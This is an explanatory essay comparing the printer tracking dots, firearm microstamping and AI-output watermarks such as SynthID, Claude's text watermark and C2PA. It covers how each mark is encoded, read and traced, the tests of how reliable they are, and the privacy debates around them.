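# Hidden Marks on Printed Pages, Cartridge Cases and AI Outputs: What Printers and Firearms Teach about AI Provenance

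## Three kinds of hidden mark and the parts they share

A provenance mark is a sign put in or on an output so that people can later check its source. Hallmarks on silver are an old and visible example. Three newer technologies use marks that people do not normally notice: yellow dots on colour laser prints, tiny characters that a pistol presses into its spent cartridge cases, and patterns that AI companies put into the text, images and sound their systems generate.

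Printer manufacturers add the dots, known as tracking dots or the machine identification code. Xerox and Canon developed the technique in the mid-1980s, when good colour copiers raised fears that people would copy banknotes on office equipment. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil liberties group, manufacturers added the dots at the request of the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting. The printer repeats a pattern of dots, each less than a millimetre across, over every page. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reports that a team led by EFF found that the pattern in one Xerox line holds the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

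Microstamping is the gun industry's counterpart, though legislators want it far more than gun makers do. A microstamp is a microscopic code on the tip of the firing pin, which the pin presses into the cartridge case when the gun fires. Police may find spent cases after a shooting but no gun. The New Jersey Attorney General (2024) wrote that a microstamp could let an examiner link a case to a particular firearm even if no one ever recovered the gun. California, New Jersey and New York all have microstamping laws, but the technology is barely used outside the laboratory. In *Commerce Dept. Explains Why Unconstitutional Microstamping is Also Ineffective* (2026), NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, put the number of privately owned American guns that use it at zero. That is an opponent's count, but it is consistent with California's timetable. The California Department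 of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping* gives 1 January 2028 as the earliest date for the state's mandate, which also depends on a finding that the parts or the guns are commercially available. Edwards (2026), writing for a gun-rights site in *California Microstamping Deadline Quietly Passes. What Happens Next?*, had seen no announcement by August of the production contracts due by 1 July. Microstamps can therefore be judged only by test firings, because there is no record of police using them.

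AI developers mark what their models generate because people increasingly cannot tell synthetic content from human-made content. SynthID, a family of systems from Google DeepMind, hides a machine-readable signal in images, video, audio and text (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). Anthropic uses a version of DeepMind's text method for its Claude models, which leaves a statistical pattern in the choice of words, according to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has required marking since 2 August 2026, with a transition period until 2 December for systems already on the market, as Le360 reported in *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*. The Act's transparency rules are meant to help people recognise AI content and to reduce deception, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on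 marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). A California law that took effect the same week covers images, video and audio but not text, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Of these two laws, only the European one covers text, but Anthropic applies its marks worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*).

A short chronology:

- Mid-1980s: Xerox and Canon develop tracking dots.
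- October 2004: News breaks that Dutch investigators have used printer serial numbers against counterfeiters.
- 2005: EFF publishes the dot code of Xerox DocuColor printers.
- October 2007: California enacts the first US microstamping mandate.
- June 2017: US authorities arrest Reality Winner over a leaked intelligence document.
- 2021: The C2PA standard for provenance metadata launches.
- September 2023: California rewrites its microstamping law.
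- 2024: Google DeepMind publishes SynthID-Text in *Nature*.
- July 2025: The California Department of Justice finds microstamping technologically viable.
- August 2026: AI marking laws take effect in the EU and California.

### From mark to person

Tracing an output to a person requires four parts. The output has to carry a mark that lasts until somebody looks for it. Somebody needs a detector, the tool (usually with a secret key) that reads the mark or tests for it. Somebody has to keep a registry of records that link what the detector reads to a device, an account or a person. And the person in the record has to be the one who made the output.

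The parts form a chain, so their reliabilities multiply:

P(correct trace) = P(mark survives) × P(detector reads it | mark survives) × P(registry has an entry | mark read) × P(entry leads to the right person | entry exists)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, for illustration, that each link holds 90% of the time. The whole chain then holds about 66% of the time, and making the mark indestructible raises that only to 73%. If the last link holds only 30% of the time, the whole chain can't do better than 30%, however good the engraving or decoding. In all three technologies, most of the engineering goes into the mark and the detector, but the failures often happen in later links.

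With printers the whole chain exists. In the procedure that EFF described, the Secret Service or the manufacturer reads the maker's name and the serial number from the dots on, say, a forged banknote, and the machine's owner is then traced through customer information. The Dutch case of 2004 concerned large-scale ticket counterfeiting. In its coverage, EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, pointed out that a handful of companies make the print engines inside machines sold under many brand names. An investigator therefore probably has few companies to ask.

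In 2005, an EFF team compared test pages that supporters had sent in, worked out how to read the dot pattern, and put a decoding program online. Anyone with a blue light and a page from a Xerox DocuColor printer could then learn the printer's serial number and when it printed the page. But the team had no customer records, and without them a serial number doesn't tell an outsider who owns the printer. The dots also identify only the machine, so they don't show who printed the page when a whole office floor shares one printer.

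There is no real case of a microstamp trace to compare with the Dutch one, so this example is imagined. A man buys a new pistol from a dealer, shoots someone and leaves a cartridge case behind. An examiner reads the code, the manufacturer's data gives the make, model and serial number, and the sales record gives the buyer, who is the shooter. If the pistol had instead been stolen from the buyer a year before the shooting, every step would work the same way, but the trace would lead the police to the victim of the theft.

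The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) raised this problem in a letter to Congress of 12 August 2026, from which NRA-ILA published extracts. The letter cited government research showing that criminals mostly get guns by theft, on the underground market, or from friends and family, so a trace to the original purchaser "may not lead directly to the perpetrator". The lobby group had good reason to choose passages unfavourable to microstamping, but the point concerns how guns change hands and would hold even if microstamping worked perfectly. A trace would still help police more than an anonymous cartridge case, because knowing where a gun was last in lawful hands gives them somewhere to start.

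Claude's text watermark is deliberately limited to indicating how likely it is that Claude was involved in a text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists fact-checkers among the groups that may apply to use its detector, along with regulators, the police, the media and researchers. A fact-checking organisation that ran a long anonymous article through the detector would get this estimate, but could not tell whether Claude wrote the article or heavily edited somebody else's. Nor could it trace the article to a user, an organisation or a conversation, since Anthropic states that neither the watermark nor its key holds any information about them. This is a zero-bit mark, which shows that a given system was involved and nothing about the user or the occasion. Tracking dots and microstamps are identifying marks, which single out a device, a user or one act of use, either directly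 or through a registry.

Anthropic's assurance covers the watermark and its key. A company that stores its users' conversations could in principle search them for a matching passage, but that would work just as well on text without a watermark.

### Accidental traces

Machines also leave marks that nobody planned. The gears and rollers of a laser printer never turn quite evenly, so toner falls in slightly lighter and darker bands, and the spacing of the bands varies from one model to another. An ordinary firing pin has fine irregularities from machining, and these scratch and dent each cartridge case in a characteristic way. Firearms examiners were comparing these marks under microscopes long before anyone proposed microstamping.

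Language models also have habits of phrasing, and companies such as Pangram sell software that looks for them. Anthropic gives as examples the sentence pattern "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and a surprising fondness for the word "quietly". These companies do not have Anthropic's key and do not test for its watermark, so their software's results and a watermark reading are separate evidence.

An investigator can trace a deliberate mark without a second object to compare it with, because its designer chooses the code and can set up the registry before the first output exists. One cartridge case with a legible microstamp is enough to find the gun's serial number. With ordinary scratches, an examiner can show that two cases probably came from the same pistol, or that a case came from a pistol on the bench, but the scratches are no help without a gun or an earlier case on file. Microstamping is an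 attempt to remove the need for that comparison.

Accidental traces have the advantage of needing nobody's cooperation. A pistol without a microstamp still scratches its cartridge cases, and a model whose developer never adopted watermarking may still overuse certain words, such as "quietly". These traces are weaker evidence, however, because people use the same words, some of them often. A watermark developer can calculate how often unmarked text would match the key by chance, but a vendor of style-based detection software has to estimate its error rate from samples of human writing, which may not resemble the essays it is later used to check.

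### Watermarks, metadata and C2PA

People often confuse two kinds of deliberate mark on digital content, watermarks and provenance metadata. A watermark is part of the content itself, carried in the pixels of an image or the word choices of a text. If someone copies a paragraph of Claude's into an email, the watermark is copied too. Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file, and anyone can remove it without changing the content. People often do so by accident. Anthropic warns its users that converting a file to another format, re-saving it or taking a screenshot can strip the metadata.

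In return, metadata can hold far more than a watermark and can be read without a secret key. Anthropic uses both. Anyone can check a file for a Claude label with a free tool, but the detector for the text watermark is still in private preview.

The main standard for provenance metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops it. Its labels are called Content Credentials. The fullest independent account of the standard is *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. The process works roughly as follows.

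1. A camera, an editing program or an AI service writes a set of statements about a file, which the standard calls assertions. They may cover the device or software, the edits, the time, the place and the creator. An AI-generated video might carry the assertion "Pure algorithmic media".
2. The software computes a cryptographic hash of the content, a short string that comes out differently if anyone alters the data. This ties the assertions to that particular file.
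3. It bundles everything into a claim and signs the claim with a private key. Only the holder of the key can produce the signature, but anyone can verify it. A certificate authority vouches for the signer.
4. A program that later opens the file recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks up whether the certificate comes from an authority on a trust list.

If someone repaints half the picture in a program that does not support C2PA, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. A program that supports C2PA can add its own signed claim, building up a history of edits.

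A valid credential therefore shows who signed the statements and that the file has not changed since, but not that the statements are true. A photograph of a staged scene can honestly carry the assertion "Digital capture sampled from real life". C2PA software reads only what a signer chose to include and does not look for signs of AI generation. A file without a credential may come from an AI system, an old camera or a messaging app that stripped the credential, and nothing in the file shows which. The World Privacy Forum noted that a missing credential can still count against the file when a system uses C2PA to gauge trust.

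C2PA can also link an AI-generated image to a person. A companion specification lets a named person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and sign a statement about their part in making a file. If an illustrator who works with an AI tool attaches such a statement, the credential is the mark, any C2PA-aware program is the detector, the identity provider's records serve as the registry, and the illustrator has chosen to be identified. Anthropic includes no identifying information in the credential that Claude attaches to a file, so that credential does not link the file to a person.

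### Four disputed questions

Arguments over all three technologies return to the same four questions, including whether such marks are legitimate and whether it matters if the people whose output carries them know about them. Lee Tien, a lawyer at EFF, objected in 2005 both to printers' tracking dots and to the "backroom deals" between government and industry.

NIST wrote that a sharpening stone or a small file can destroy a microstamp and leave the gun in working order, and Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes its watermark. People still disagree about how useful a mark is if it catches only the careless.

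Hidden marks may chill lawful speech, meaning that people give it up because they fear identification or punishment. Tien had in mind underground political and religious pamphlets like the Soviet samizdat, whose writers depended on the anonymity of plain paper. According to the World Privacy Forum, the C2PA coalition acknowledges in its documents on possible harms that its framework could be used to suppress speech.

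Another question is who should govern the marks, which includes deciding who must apply them, holding the detectors and registries, and limiting how the marks are used. When the printer dots became public, the Secret Service said it used them only in criminal counterfeiting investigations. EFF replied that no law restricted it to that use.

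## What a mark records

The payload of a mark is the information it carries, measured in bits. A mark with n bits can take 2ⁿ different values, so each extra bit doubles the number of things it can identify. Ten bits are enough for about a thousand things and twenty for about a million.

Payloads differ most in how specific they are. Some identify only the maker or model, such as "Xerox DocuColor" or "Claude". Others identify an individual device or user, usually by a serial or account number. The most specific identify a single use, such as one page printed at 6:20 on a certain day, or one image generated in response to one request. With the right records, an investigator can work from specific to general. For example, a serial number leads to the model, and a log of requests leads from an image to the account that requested it. A model name alone can't lead back to a particular page, because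 a great many pages share it.

### Decoding a DocuColor page

EFF published its whole method for reading the Xerox dots, so a patient person can do it by hand. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid 15 columns wide and 8 rows high. Neighbouring copies of the grid on a page are slightly offset from one another. Each of the 120 positions holds either a yellow dot, which counts as 1, or nothing, which counts as 0. The reading goes like this:

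1. Photograph one copy of the grid under blue light and magnification, and number the columns 1 to 15 from the left.
2. Set aside the top row and column 1. They hold parity bits, which serve only to check the rest. That leaves 14 columns of seven bits, or 98 bits of data.
3. In each remaining column, give the seven rows the values 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 from top to bottom, and add up the values wherever there is a dot.
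4. Look up what the column stands for.

The program that EFF released with the guide, *DocuColor pattern interpretation* (2005), shows how to do the last step. Column 2 holds the minute, column 5 the hour, column 6 the day, column 7 the month and column 8 the year. The serial number runs from right to left through columns 14, 13, 12 and 11, with two decimal digits in each, and printers with six-digit numbers may use only the last three of those columns. The program prints the value of column 15 but labels it unknown. It takes no data from columns 3, 4, 9 and 10, which fits the guide's estimate that about four of the fourteen columns are typically unused. That leaves ten useful columns, or 70 bits.

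Errata Security's *How The Intercept Outed Reality Winner* (2017) reproduces Tim Bennett's reading of the dots on the intelligence document leaked in the Reality Winner case. Bennett read the time and date as 6:20 on 9 May 2017 and the printer's number as 5429535218. The number's ten digits fill five columns. In EFF's layout, the last eight are the serial number, 29535218, and the first two, 54, come from column 15. The table shows the dots that each column must contain, worked out from Bennett's reading.

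| Column | Field | Value | Rows with a dot | Dot in the top row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Minute | 20 | 16, 4 | Yes |
| 5 | Hour | 6 | 4, 2 | Yes |
| 6 | Day | 9 | 8, 1 | Yes |
| 7 | Month | 5 | 4, 1 | Yes |
| 8 | Year | 17 | 16, 1 | Yes |
| 11 | Serial number, last two digits | 18 | 16, 2 | Yes |
| 12 | Serial number, fifth and sixth digits | 52 | 32, 16, 4 | No |
| 13 | Serial number, third and fourth digits | 53 | 32, 16, 4, 1 | Yes |
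| 14 | Serial number, first two digits | 29 | 16, 8, 4, 1 | Yes |
| 15 | Unknown | 54 | 32, 16, 4, 2 | Yes |

The data dots in column 2 sit in the rows worth 16 and 4, which add up to 20, the minute. The DocuColor code uses odd parity, meaning that every column must contain an odd number of dots. Column 2 has only two data dots, so the printer adds a third in the top row. Column 12 already has three dots for the value 52, so its top position stays empty. Every row except the top one must also contain an odd number of dots, and column 1 supplies the extra dot where a row needs it.

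If a reader misses the dot worth 16 in column 2, perhaps because a letter covers it, the minute comes out as 4. But column 2 then has only two dots, and the row worth 16 also has an even number, so both fail the parity check. They cross at one position, which EFF's program changes from empty to filled, and the minute is 20 again. If a column fails the check but no row does, the misread position must be in the top row, whose parity the program does not check.

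Two misread dots in different rows and columns produce two faulty rows and two faulty columns. These cross at four places, and nothing in the grid shows which two are wrong. The program then warns that it cannot correct the errors and decodes the faulty grid anyway. If more than three rows or columns fail, it suggests that the user probably did not enter a genuine DocuColor pattern. A reader can then try another copy of the grid elsewhere on the page.

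The year column has only two digits. EFF's programmers read values from 70 to 99 as 1970 to 1999 and all others as years in the twenty-first century, and they noted in a code comment that they were guessing. The recorded time can also be no more accurate than the printer's clock.

The fields fall into two groups, which EFF found by printing the same page repeatedly on one printer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*. The rightmost part of the grid stayed the same, so it had to describe the machine. Other parts changed step by step, so they had to describe the occasion of printing. Seth Schoen, EFF's staff technologist, had expected a serial and model number and was surprised to find the time as well. He said he could tell whether two pages came from the same printer and which was printed first, which requires only the payload and no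 customer records.

### What outsiders can learn from other printers

At that point EFF had decoded only the dots from the DocuColor line, although Schoen had seen dots from all kinds of machines, including a $299 Dell printer. Other makers arrange their dots differently, so the DocuColor key does not decode them.

A printer's dot pattern can help narrow down a page's source even when nobody has decoded it. In *Automatic Counterfeit Protection System Code Classification*, van Beusekom, Schreyer and Breuel tested software on 67 test pages from EFF's collection. The software measured only the distance after which the pattern repeats, which ranges from 0.16 to 1.28 inches across the known types. It found the correct vertical distance on 91% of the pages, and both the vertical and the horizontal distance on 85%. Several models, or even several manufacturers, can share the same distance, so the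 method cannot identify a particular machine. Van Beusekom and colleagues suggested that a company could use it to check incoming invoices, because a sudden change in the pattern on a regular supplier's pages may mean that somebody has forged one.

The Recycler's *German researchers can evade printer security dots* reports that researchers at TU Dresden found four more patterns, of 48 to 98 bits. If nobody has published the key to a code, an outsider can see that a page carries the code, and can often identify its family, but cannot read its fields. Even for the DocuColor, EFF's program does not give the meaning of column 15.

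### The serial number on a cartridge case

A microstamp records much simpler information. California *Penal Code section 27531* defines it by function, as characters on a spent case that can lead an examiner to the serial number of the gun that fired it. The 2018 text of the California Department of Justice's earlier rules was more detailed. Under those rules, the characters identified the pistol's make, model and serial number, and an investigator could then trace the pistol through the department's system.

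The present wording leaves engineers more freedom. A manufacturer could engrave the serial number or an arbitrary code matched to it in a list. Either would fit in a small space. Eight characters drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits give 36⁸ (about 2.8 trillion) combinations, or a little over 41 bits.

The code contains no information about the owner, the shooter, or the date and time. A printer generates its pattern each time it prints and can include the minute, but the characters engraved on a firing pin don't change, so every shot leaves the same code. If police find ten cases with the same code in a car park, they know that one pin struck all ten, but they can't tell from the code whether that happened in a single evening or over six months. A microstamp therefore identifies only the device, whereas the DocuColor dots also identify the act of printing.

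The code identifies the firing pin rather than the pistol. According to the California Department of Justice, current state law allows a dealer or gunsmith, as well as the manufacturer, to install a microstamping part in a pistol. The trace works only if the code on the part matches the pistol it ends up in, or if somebody records the pairing correctly.

### How much an image can hold

An AI image has far more room for a payload than a printed grid or the tip of a firing pin. In one common design, a neural network called the encoder slightly changes the pixels to embed the bits, and a second network, the decoder, recovers them from the changed image. Designers want the mark to be invisible, survive editing and carry many bits, but pursuing any one of these aims makes the others harder to achieve. If the mark is allowed to be visible, for example, it can carry a large payload that survives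 editing.

In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested SynthID-O, a version that Google DeepMind offers to partner companies. It puts a 136-bit payload into an image of 512 by 512 pixels, nearly twice the useful content of a DocuColor grid. They marked 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and applied 30 common edits, such as rotation, compression, colour filters and overlaid text. The decoder recovered 99.59% of the bits when the strength of each edit varied at random, and 98.07% when each edit was at its harshest. The hardest case was several edits combined at full strength, where it recovered 89.46%.

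These percentages are for single bits, but an account number is useful only if every bit is right. At 99.59% accuracy, a 136-bit payload has an average of about 0.56 wrong bits (136 × 0.0041). If errors were independent, only about 57% of images would yield a perfect payload, and about 7% at the harshest settings. The real shares should be higher, because errors probably cluster in the most badly damaged images. Still, the calculation shows why nobody would want to put a bare account number into the pixels. Gowal and colleagues tested without error correction, and a working system would use some of its bits for it.

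Microsoft's *InvisMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) embeds 256 bits in an image. Of these, 128 are a universally unique identifier, or UUID, a number long enough that no two items should ever share one. The rest are for error correction, like the DocuColor's parity bits, but they can repair several mistakes at once. The team tested the system on 900 high-resolution photographs and 900 images from OpenAI's generator DALL·E 3, with 14 kinds of edit. The decoder got about 99% of the bits right on average and more than 97% in the worst cases, which were compression and cropping. In the hardest case, compressed DALL·E 3 images, about six bits in every 256 were wrong, but the software still recovered the complete identifier from 92.7% of the images.

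Both teams tested their own systems and chose their own edits. In InvisMark's tests, crops removed at most a quarter of the picture and rotations were at most ten degrees. When Gowal and colleagues ran InvisMark's public 100-bit version through their 30 edits at 512 by 512 pixels, it recovered only 79% of the bits, while guessing would recover 50%. Xu and colleagues had designed it for larger images, so the comparison may understate its performance. There is little doubt about the capacity, since both systems put well over a hundred bits into a picture and read most of them back after ordinary editing.

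InvisMark's identifier is a pointer to a database entry, for instance the C2PA record of an image whose metadata has been lost. Somebody who cracked a decoder like InvisMark's would get 128 bits that mean nothing without the database. By contrast, the DocuColor dots encode the date itself, so once EFF had the key, it could read the date off a page without help from Xerox.

### Numbering every user and every image

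Giving every person a unique number takes few bits. A service with a billion users needs 30, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, and all eight billion people on Earth need 33. Google's systems had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by the time of the SynthID-Image paper, and 34 bits would give each one its own number. If everybody alive generated a thousand images a day for a hundred years, 59 bits would be enough to number every image.

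A time stamp also needs only 32 bits, enough to identify any of the roughly 3.2 billion seconds in a century. Identifying both any person on Earth and any second of the century therefore takes 65 bits, less than half of what SynthID-O can hold.

These counts assume that somebody assigns the numbers in order. If many computers pick them independently at random, the numbers need more bits to avoid duplicates. Ten billion items make about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, so with random 64-bit numbers roughly three pairs would share a number by chance. With 128 random bits, the chance of any duplicate is negligible, which is why engineers often use identifiers of that length.

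California's AI Transparency Act requires a hidden disclosure that conveys, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable, the name of the provider, the name and version of the AI system, the time and date when the system created or altered the content, and a unique identifier. The provider may put this information in the disclosure itself or have the disclosure link to a permanent web page. A provider that wanted to encode all of it in the pixels as numbers could use 16 bits for the provider (enough for 65,536 companies), 16 for the system and version, 32 for the time and 64 for the identifier. These 128 bits would fit in SynthID-O's payload with eight bits to spare, which leaves no room for serious error correction. Embedding only the identifier and keeping the rest in a record would be more robust.

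The list has no field for the user. But if a provider gives each image its own number, that number identifies a single use. If the provider also logs which account made each image, the number can be traced to the account. Whether it can be traced to a person depends on the log, and nobody can tell from the image whether a log exists.

brand's *Spymarks, not Watermarks* (2026), an essay against hidden identifiers, points out that 136 bits can hold a 64-bit database number with 72 left over for error correction, and concludes that SynthID can link an image to its user's records. The essay is right about capacity but offers no evidence that Google embeds such a number in its users' images. The worry does have a basis in what the engineers have written. Gowal and colleagues write that a useful provenance system should be able to tell apart content from different actors, and they list generative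 models, customers and users among the things a payload may distinguish.

### Zero-bit marks and identifying marks

Claude's text watermark, by contrast, is a zero-bit mark, which carries no message beyond its own presence. Text also gives designers less to work with. A 512-by-512 picture has 262,144 pixels, while a paragraph has perhaps a couple of hundred words, and grammar or sense determines many of them. An essay-length text could in principle hold an identifier. The example in brand uses eight word choices to encode the number 173 in eight bits, though a scheme that had to survive editing would need many more words.

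A zero-bit technique can also identify people, without any change to the technique, if a company gives each customer a separate secret key. Suppose it has a million customers. Each text still contains only the statistical trace of one key, but the company can try all million keys on a text and see which one fits. This gives it about 20 bits of information, enough to pick out the customer. The company would also have to set a stricter threshold, because a million tests produce many more chance matches than one. Anthropic's assurance that its key holds no information about users is therefore as important as its assurance about the watermark.

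Image watermarks can also be read in two ways. Gowal and colleagues built SynthID-Image so that detecting the mark and decoding its payload are separate operations, and they note that a detector does not always need to decode the payload. A company could offer the public a tool that detects only whether its AI made a picture, and keep the payload reader for itself. A journalist using the public tool would then find what looks like a zero-bit mark, even if the company could read an account number from the same pixels.

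The person who made the picture would see no difference. During development, Gowal and colleagues showed an original and its marked copy side by side to team members who had learned what the marks looked like, and asked which was which. They aimed for answers close to chance. If experts comparing both versions can barely find the mark, an ordinary user with one version cannot judge how many bits it holds.

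EFF's method of comparing printed pages would not help much either. It worked because the same page, printed twice, had the same dots except for those that encoded the time. SynthID's watermark pattern was designed to depend on the picture, to stop people copying it from one image to another. Two images from one account will therefore have different patterns whether or not they share a payload, and comparing them by eye or with simple software will not show which part of the mark identifies the account and which identifies the occasion.

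## How reliably a mark can be read

A detector can miss a mark that is there, or it can make a false match by reporting a mark that is not there or reading one code as another. The missed-mark rate is the share of marked outputs that the detector fails to recognise, and the false-match rate is the share of other outputs that it wrongly attributes to the source. A single accuracy figure can hide both rates. If one text in a hundred comes from Claude, a detector that never finds anything is right 99% of the time.

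How low the rates of false matches and missed marks must be depends on the use. Detectives who look up a code from a cartridge case want a lead, which they will check against witnesses, phone records and other evidence. They can tolerate some false matches, though each one may send police to an innocent person's door. Missed marks are worse for them, because an illegible code gives them no lead. At a trial, false matches matter more, because the prosecutor asks the jury to rely on the match. False matches must therefore be very rare, and someone must have measured their rate.

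PCAST, a council of scientific advisers to the US president, argued that only "black box" studies can establish how often firearms examiners make mistakes when they compare ordinary scratches on bullets and shell casings. In such a study, examiners judge samples whose source the researchers know, and the researchers count the wrong answers. Several courts then cited PCAST when they limited what examiners may say about the source of a bullet or casing. The US Department of Justice rejects PCAST's claim. Microstamps would face the same dispute, because an examiner still has to look at a dent and decide what it shows.

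### Engraving the pin and stamping the case

Todd Lizotte of ID Dynamics developed the engraving method, which resembles the way manufacturers put codes on computer chips. An ultraviolet laser cuts tiny characters into the tip of a firing pin, which is typically about 0.075 inches (just under two millimetres) across. A reader needs about 20× magnification to see them. California's 2007 law required the make, model and serial number, but fitting them all on the pin would have meant very small characters. The company instead used eight larger ones in two rows of four and relied on a database for the rest. It cut some of the pins in mirror image so that the stamped code would read the right way round.

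When somebody fires the pistol, the following happens:

1. The pin strikes the primer, a small cup of soft metal in the base of the cartridge, and leaves a dent with the characters at the bottom.
2. The blow sets off the priming compound, which ignites the powder. The gas drives the bullet out and pushes the case backwards.
3. The pistol pulls the empty case out of the chamber and throws it clear.

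Firing takes a fraction of a second, and several things can spoil the code. The dent may be too shallow. The pin may strike twice and print one set of characters over another. The case may start to move before the pin has pulled back, so the pin scrapes across the fresh characters, which examiners call drag. With a weak primer, the pressure can make the metal bulge around the pin and distort the dent. Powder residue and bits of primer also collect between the characters on the pin.

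### What the test firings found

In 2006 George Krivosta, an examiner at the Suffolk County Crime Laboratory in New York State, published one of the first outside tests. He recovered the full eight-character code from only 54% of the cases, according to Pew Pew Tactical's *Federal Review Finds Microstamping Technology Isn't Reliable*. Two years later Lizotte and his colleague Orest Ohar reported that the codes in the inventors' own tests were legible 97% of the time, even after 1,500 rounds from a Colt pistol and 2,500 from a Smith & Wesson. The Smoking Gun, a website that supports microstamping, cites that figure.

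The most detailed tests come from the University of California, Davis. *What Micro Serialized Firing Pins Can Add to Firearm Identification* (Howitt, Tulleners and Beddow, 2008) reports on nine kinds of gun. The researchers put engraved pins in six identical Smith & Wesson pistols that highway patrol cadets used in training, and each cadet fired about 2,500 rounds. They also fired eight other guns, switching between brands of ammunition, and examined every cartridge case under the kind of microscope that crime laboratories have. They counted a character only if all of it was legible.

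| Gun | Rounds fired | Characters legible, average | Range for single cases | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMT .380 pistol | 700 | 95% | 25–100% | Shallow dents |
| Sig Sauer .40 pistol | 1,000 | 94% | 0–100% | Drag |
| Smith & Wesson .40 pistols (six) | About 2,500 each | 90% | 38–100% | Drag, some double strikes |
| Colt AR-15 rifle | 760 | 88% | 0–100% | Wear |
| SeeCamp .25 pistol | 394 | 78% | 13–100% | Repeated strikes on 356 cases |
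| Colt .45 pistol | 750 | 76% | 0–100% | Repeated strikes on 459 cases |
| Mossberg shotgun | 852 | 50% | 0–100% | Flattened characters |
| Norinco AK rifle | About 600 | 41% | 0–100% | Repeated strikes on every case |
| Ruger .22 pistol | 250 | 16% | 0–38% | Pin strikes the hard rim, not a primer |

The two studies are closer than they look, because the averages count legible characters and Krivosta's 54% counts complete codes. If each of eight characters is legible 93% of the time and failures are independent, all eight are legible about 55% of the time. At 90% per character, that falls to 43%. Failures probably cluster, because one scrape can wipe out half a row, so more codes would be complete at the same per-character rate.

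The Smith & Wesson figure rests on a small sample of 102 cases, 17 from each of six pistols, out of roughly 15,000 shots. After 2,500 rounds, which Howitt and colleagues considered an adequate test given the working life of most semi-automatic pistols, the letters and digits on five of the six pins had changed only slightly. On the sixth, the "W1" had flattened, making those two characters and some of their neighbours illegible on the cases. With the shotgun, the share of legible characters fell from 98% in the first fifty shots to 16% in the last fifty.

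Ammunition mattered as much as the gun. The transfer rate varied by brand and was usually much the same when the team retested a brand several hundred rounds later. Some makers stamp their own letter into the primer, which interfered with the code. An investigator can't choose the shooter's ammunition, so a laboratory that tests only one good brand will overestimate how often the code can be read in real cases.

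The pins also carried other codes designed by ID Dynamics, including a ring of dots or notches around the letters and bars down the side of the tip. The bars were meant to survive if somebody removed the letters, but they often failed to print at all because the dent was too shallow for the side of the pin to touch the metal. The notches did better, and on the Colt .45 they transferred more reliably than the letters (90% against 76%). But the researchers could only count the notches, not read them, because patents kept them from learning how to decode them. They concluded that only the letters and digits had the potential to transfer information reliably.

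Nearly all these figures measure missed marks. Michael Beddow, who counted the characters, knew the code on each pin, and someone who expects a 3 is more likely to see one in a smudged dent. The team therefore asked impartial viewers to count the legible characters on 16 of the cases, a sensible check but far too small to estimate how often an examiner would read a wrong code. In its August 2026 letter to Congress, NIST wrote that nobody had yet run a large independent blind study, and that the existing work used few observers and one manufacturer's stamps. It said these limits "currently preclude reliable estimates for error rates under real-world conditions", as quoted in CAT Outdoors' *A Sharpening Stone Defeats the Tech California Wants on Every New Pistol*.

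### Deliberate defacement

Howitt and colleagues also tried to destroy the codes with household tools. They rubbed the AMT pistol's pin on a sharpening stone for 30 seconds, put it back and fired ten rounds. No letter, digit or notch appeared on any case, though one had two faint bars. They tapped the Sig Sauer's pin with a hammer for 30 seconds. None of the next ten cases had a legible letter or digit, although about a fifth of the notches still appeared.

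Both pins were out of the gun at the time. The researchers thought it would be extremely difficult to deface a pin inside the pistol, so the owner has to take it out first. Removing and replacing a pin took them from 30 seconds for the Colt .45 to four and a half minutes for the Ruger, mostly with a punch and sometimes a hammer. That is easy for someone who has decided to do it and knows which part to take out, but it won't happen by accident, as the loss of a file's metadata often does.

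The team judged a mandate for all new semi-automatic pistols in California "counter-indicated" until the technology had been tested more widely, and proposed a pilot with about 3,000 firing pins. In the same year *Ballistic Imaging*, a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended against a national database of images from test firings of every new gun. It suggested more research on microstamping as another way to find where a gun was first sold. NSSF, the gun industry's trade association, quotes the council's call for studies of durability, tampering and cost. The council was asking whether the marks could supply leads, so even a favourable answer would not have settled whether they could serve as proof.

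### The 2025 California report

The California Department of Justice announced on 18 July 2025 that engraved firing pins can imprint a code on spent cases, a finding required before the state's mandate could go ahead. Its laboratory examined ten cases from each of two pistols, a 9 mm Glock and a .45 Smith & Wesson, and found identifiable microstamps, according to The Smoking Gun's *California Finds Microstamping Viable*. The pins came from TACLABS, a company founded by the technology's inventors. The department also relied on older studies and on New Jersey's investigation.

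With only twenty cases, the true failure rate could be around 14% even if every code had been perfect, because a method that fails that often produces twenty successes in a row about one time in twenty. Results from two pistols are also weak evidence about the hundreds of other models on sale, since the Davis results ranged from 16% to 95% across nine.

Critics in the gun world emphasized the results of New Jersey's test. Pew Pew Tactical reports that only one of the ten cases examined had a complete code, yet the state declared microstamping viable. The question the state had to answer partly explains this. The New Jersey SAFE Office's *Microstamping Viability Report* (2024) assesses whether technology exists that can regularly put a "readily associable mark" on a spent case, including after sustained firing. A code missing one or two characters may meet that standard. NSSF had long said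 that microstamping was not "ready for prime time", and it still called the technology unreliable in August 2026, according to Knighton (2026), in *NSSF*.

NIST's letter gave the critics some support, but less than some of them claimed. Pew Pew Tactical wrote that NIST had concluded that microstamping does not produce repeatable, legible codes, but the sentence it quotes is milder: "There is significant disagreement regarding the viability of this technology." NIST ran no tests of its own. It reviewed other studies, including some that recorded legible codes after as many as 2,500 rounds, and found that legibility varied with the gun, the shape of the pin and the ammunition. According to NRA-ILA, it also passed on firearms examiners' concern that pins wear and residue fills the engraving. Howitt and colleagues had seen all of these effects in 2008.

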